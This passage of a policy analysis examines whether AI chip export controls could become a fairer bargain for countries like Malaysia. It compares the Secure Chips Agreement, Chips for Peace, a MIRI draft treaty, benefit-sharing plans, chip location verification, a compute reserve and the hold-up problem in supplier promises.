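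A Malaysian buyer could do the same by inviting Huawei to bid and then asking Washington for a quicker licence. Malaysia quickly retreated from its Huawei announcement in 2025, which shows how little use that threat was at the time. If China had a competitive chip, the United States would have to choose between relaxing its conditions and punishing countries that bought from China. It already has some basis for punishing them, because BIS warned against using Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025.

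The effect would probably come in stages. Running a model is less demanding than training one, so Chinese chips could become good enough for most commercial services while American chips remained necessary for frontier work. Malaysia and Brazil would then have little reason to obey a rule that mainly restricted ordinary business. Thailand, an American treaty ally, and the Gulf states, which rely on American protection, might comply longer. China would also need chips to spare, and it has little reason to export many while its own companies are short of compute.

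Pressure best explains the evidence so far, so if good substitutes become available, compliance will most likely decline gradually among countries that are not close American allies. Companies would buy Chinese servers, and governments would put less effort into finding smuggled American ones.

A large chip export business could also lead China to want limits on sales. In the 1950s the superpowers competed to share nuclear technology with their allies, but by 1975 they were jointly restricting its sale. If Chinese chips started reaching groups that China feared, it would have its own reasons to inspect buyers and refuse some of them. Malaysia's two suppliers might then begin to agree on what it could buy.

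## Proposals to add the missing terms to chip controls

If Chinese chips become good substitutes, the United States may have to offer countries such as Malaysia something in return for complying with chip controls. Several proposals would turn the controls into such a bargain. An excluded state would want to know whether it could join, what it would receive, whether the United States and China would accept limits too, and what would happen if a supplier changed its mind.

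### The Secure Chips Agreement

The most direct attempt to copy the NPT is the Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield proposed in a paper written in 2024 and posted in 2025. Under it, a new International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards and check that countries apply them.

If Malaysia wanted to import chips under the agreement, it would first have to pass a law regulating the largest training runs. Developers would have to assess the risks before starting, protect their models from theft and let independent evaluators test them before release. Large data centres would have to report how they used their chips. The agency would then examine how well Malaysia enforced the law. Members could sell Malaysia advanced chips in large quantities only after the agency certified that it met the standard. Article III of the NPT sets a similar condition for nuclear exports.

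An effective refusal to supply chips would require only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to take part. They would start with a registry of who owns each advanced chip, which could begin with reports from just six companies. Next they would add random audits and make the last recorded holder responsible for any missing chip. They would then require security features in the chips, and only later withhold chips from countries outside the agency. The IAEA needed about thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement, and Belfield expects the AI institutions to take years or decades.

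For Malaysia, the main attraction is a published standard that it could meet, which the November 2026 rule does not offer. China's position is less clear. Belfield says the agreement would give China a path back to advanced chips, but thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. In that case, the agency would not examine China, so China could hardly earn a certificate.

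A certificate would also permit sales but not oblige anyone to sell or lend money. The agency would have a duty to promote access and share benefits, but Belfield gives no amounts. American developers would have to follow safety rules, but the United States could own unlimited compute. The same paper proposes that the United States and its allies run frontier training jointly.

The agreement also does not protect a certified country whose supplier stops selling. Belfield counts it as an advantage that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips, because a state that breaks the rules soon falls behind. A state that kept the rules but lost its supply would fall behind just as quickly.

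Belfield admits that critics may attack the agreement, like the NPT, for "setting up an unfair divide" between states, and that the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent its limits. Belfield replies that chip controls already exist and have support from both American parties, so critics must compare the agreement with those controls. This is a fair reply to Malaysia, which would gain a way to qualify. But as written, the agreement still offers less than the NPT because it has no pledge by the leading states to give up their advantage.

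### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) focuses more on what members would get. The name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and together keep advanced chips and cloud computing from countries that could undercut the rules. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation.

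Under O'Keefe's proposal, the countries that profit most from AI would be "obligated to contribute", a much stronger commitment than Pax Silica's promise to make an effort. Recipients could choose among low-cost access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help draft the terms from the start, partly because many developing countries were disappointed by nuclear aid and can also turn to China.

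Most states willing to accept the rules could join, and a member that broke them would risk expulsion and the loss of hardware and software. O'Keefe also suggests procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone, but does not say how these would work.

Later writers have mostly discussed whom to admit and why the leading countries would pay. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, in the Harvard law journal JOLT Digest, supports the plan but asks what the United States would gain by sharing its best technology. It also warns that excluded countries might learn to make their own chips and form a rival group, so it favors inviting some countries that are not like-minded.

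In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) prefer a group limited to democracies. Members would speed up approval of each other's data centres and work together on supply chains and safety. The plan might bring more compute to Australia or Italy, but it would exclude Vietnam.

O'Keefe left open whether only democracies could join Chips for Peace. If China succeeded in building its own chip industry, the plan would be much weaker without China as a member. The plan also works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that wants the best AI for its own military would find it harder to regulate them that way.

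### A draft treaty that binds the United States and China

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that if anyone used present methods to build artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all mental tasks), humans would go extinct. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as an illustration, noting that they are not experts in international law. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, published a closely related plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

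*Article I* of the draft treaty bars every party from developing superintelligence and requires each to prevent others from doing so on its territory. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that this article follows Article I of the NPT, but the NPT's article applies to states that keep their weapons, whereas the draft treaty's ban has no exempt parties.

Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as many operations as the ban would allow. A cluster of 760 H100s, the size at which the November 2026 rule starts to apply, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days.

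Under the proposal, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level of computation, so a small company could keep a few chips without becoming a serious danger.

Existing models could keep running, and parties could normally sell each other chips. The notes on the chip article at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* express more caution about chipmaking equipment, because a country could join, build factories and then withdraw.

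Only this plan of the three offers China real American restraint, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead. Smaller states would get less influence. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, although other powerful states could join later. Malaysia would have the same training limits as the United States but no vote on the council. Under the NPT, by contrast, an amendment binds only states that ratify it.

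The website's notes list the ability to own and make chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. *Article XII* authorises members to make such responses against dangerous AI development anywhere and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose starting with transparency measures. They think a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt lasting decades. A government that thinks the risk is much smaller would see the halt as a very large sacrifice for a modest benefit.

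| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | Draft treaty and MIRI plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Countries that pass inspection; China doubtful | Most states; China left open | Any state |
| What members receive | Permission to buy chips | A share of benefits, still to be negotiated | Normal chip sales for monitored use |
| Limits on leading states | Safety rules, no cap on compute | Safety rules, no cap on compute | The same training ban as other members |
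| Protection if a supplier stops selling | None | Procedures still to be designed | No guarantee for smaller states |

### Plans to share the benefits of AI

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, not just to have the opportunity to benefit. They do not propose a detailed system for meeting this claim.

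*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) discusses sharing compute and other resources, access to AI systems, or profits from AI. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres with a duty to serve developing countries, transparent rules on who qualifies, and independent review. Development banks and donors would help pay for access.

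*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that shared resources could persuade countries far from the frontier to sign. But donors would have to keep paying. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023, and expect recipients to be sceptical of new promises.

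They also warn that benefit sharing can be a form of coercion. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for a deal that preserves its lead. Malaysia has been in a similar position since November 2026, because an American offer of assured supply would partly give back what its companies had just lost.

### Whether sharing compute spreads the danger

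The strongest practical objection to these plans is that sharing compute may increase the risks the controls are meant to reduce. More people could misuse powerful AI, and more developers could enter the race for the best models and cut back on safety testing. Dennis and colleagues think the harm could even outweigh the benefits. Sharing could also reduce competition, since a country that expects part of the gains has less reason to compete. But it could tempt a country to start competing when it had previously been too far behind to try.

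The strength of the objection depends on what the supplier shares. Sharing cash or a program that reads X-rays adds little danger. A supplier can monitor rented compute and cut it off, but it cannot easily recover 50,000 chips from another country's data centre or ever be sure of recovering every copy of a model's weights. O'Keefe worries about a recipient that collects such assets and then leaves the agreement.

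The danger from a given number of chips also grows as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a cluster could after three years do work that would have required a cluster 27 times as large at the start. A supplier that had promised a fixed number of chips would therefore have a growing reason to reduce deliveries or demand stricter checks. MIRI's plan would restrict research on algorithms to slow these gains, but many governments would find that hard to accept.

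### Chips that prove how their owners use them

A buyer could reduce the danger, and perhaps win better terms, by proving that it used its chips only for permitted work. *Part III* of a series on security features for chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor, housed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that could issue verifiable statements about the chip's work. An operator in Johor might show that it had run existing models all month and trained nothing above an agreed size, without revealing its customers' data.

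Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is cautiously optimistic about such checks. States have already let inspectors into sensitive nuclear sites, and Baker thinks AI inspections need not be harder to accept. But engineers would first have to develop secure methods that protect secrets, and governments would need to start with a limited system they could expand.

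A location check may come sooner because it is simpler. A verifier sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. A signal from a verifier near Johor needs at least 26 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, and back, so a quicker reply would show that the chip is not in Shenzhen. In April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* reported that the US Congress was considering a bill that would require companies to verify where their chips are.

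The buyer also has to trust the extra processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest having rival states design parts of it together, watch the factories and test perhaps one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, testers would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of picking at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be less than 10 percent, so the random tests would need support from the other checks.

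Location checks would address BIS's concern about chips being diverted from Malaysia. They would not satisfy the part of the November 2026 rule that concerns Chinese customers, because a chip's location doesn't show where the company renting it is headquartered. BIS would have to regulate the computing work and focus less on who ordered it.

### A compute reserve

An international body could in principle hold chips in reserve, as the IAEA fuel bank holds uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions the fuel bank as a precedent for a proposed body on AI development and access. Unlike uranium, though, chips quickly go out of date.

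If the body bought 50,000 advanced chips at $30,000 each, the reserve would cost $1.5 billion, about ten times what donors gave for the fuel bank. If the best chips double in speed every two years, the reserve would lose about 29 percent of its computing power relative to the best chips each year. Replacing that share would cost about $440 million a year at the same price per chip, nearly three times the IAEA's technical assistance spending in 2024. The chips would also sit idle during a shortage. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can add compute.

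Keeping the chips in a working data centre would make more sense than storing them in a warehouse. The international body could rent them out in normal times and give priority to any country that lost its supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt centre with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month, so rent might cover the cost of replacing the chips. Ordinary customers would have to accept that an emergency could interrupt their work.

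Such a reserve would be most useful when a provider suddenly cut off rented compute or access to a model, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. A hospital could switch to an open-weight model already running on the reserve. The reserve would do less for a country that could not buy chips for years, because 50,000 chips shared among many members could not support a whole AI industry.

US law is also an obstacle. American controls continue to apply to advanced chips after delivery, so even a reserve in Kazakhstan would need US permission to supply some customers. Unless it gave the reserve a lasting exemption, the United States, the government most likely to stop a country's supply, could also close the reserve to that country.

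Safety conditions could exclude other states. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that states that break the rules lose access to shared compute. This is a reasonable safeguard, but as with the fuel bank, it could leave out the states most likely to lose their ordinary suppliers.

### Why a supplier would keep its promise

A supplier may have good reason to offer fair terms at the start and much less reason to honour them later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 5 a year to Malaysia on the promised terms and 2 on harsher ones, while buying Chinese chips instead is worth 3. Malaysia would accept the promised terms and reject the harsher ones.

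Now suppose Malaysia signs, builds everything around American hardware and promises not to buy from China. After several years, switching to Chinese chips is worth only 1 to Malaysia, because it would have to retrain its engineers and replace its software. Washington can then impose the harsher terms, since they are still worth 2 to Malaysia. In what economists call a hold-up problem, a Malaysian government that expected this would choose Chinese chips from the start, even though Malaysia and the United States would both have gained from the original deal.

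Advanced AI could make the problem worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks what recourse others would have if a party with unilateral control of AI development broke an agreement. If that party no longer needed anyone's trade or cooperation, the others might be left with only what it had already given them.

American law would offer some protection, but Congress can change its own laws, and its 1978 act on nuclear exports reopened existing agreements. Concern for its reputation might also encourage the United States to keep its promises, since breaking one to Malaysia would give Thailand reason to distrust it. But Chatham House calls recent American chip policy "inconsistent and mercurial", and thinks allies already have reason to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control.

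Some safety features would leave buyers even more exposed. Belfield's agreement might include chips that slow down or stop without regular approval from a remote authority. That would discourage smuggling, but it could also let the United States switch off a data centre that had followed all the rules. Belfield also mentions control by several parties as a possible feature. If cutting off a chip required approval from several governments, including some chosen by the buyers, the United States could not do it alone.

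The most reliable protection is probably to keep a good alternative. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" develop advanced AI together, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. In the example, Malaysia could refuse the harsher terms if such a project or continued trade with China kept its alternative worth 3. But keeping an alternative would be expensive, and a supplier worried about proliferation might object to it even though it made the supplier's promise credible.

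The countries could also exchange smaller concessions in stages. Malaysia could admit inspectors and report on its data centres for as long as the chips kept coming, and stop if they did not. That way, it would not have to give up much before finding out whether Washington was keeping its promise.

This would not work if the United States demanded that China close its chip factories, because China would need far longer to rebuild the industry than the United States would need to cancel an export licence. A mutual limit on training suits China better, because under MIRI's plan both countries would keep their chips and either could resume large training runs if the other cheated. Malaysia has far fewer chips, so it could not make a comparable threat.
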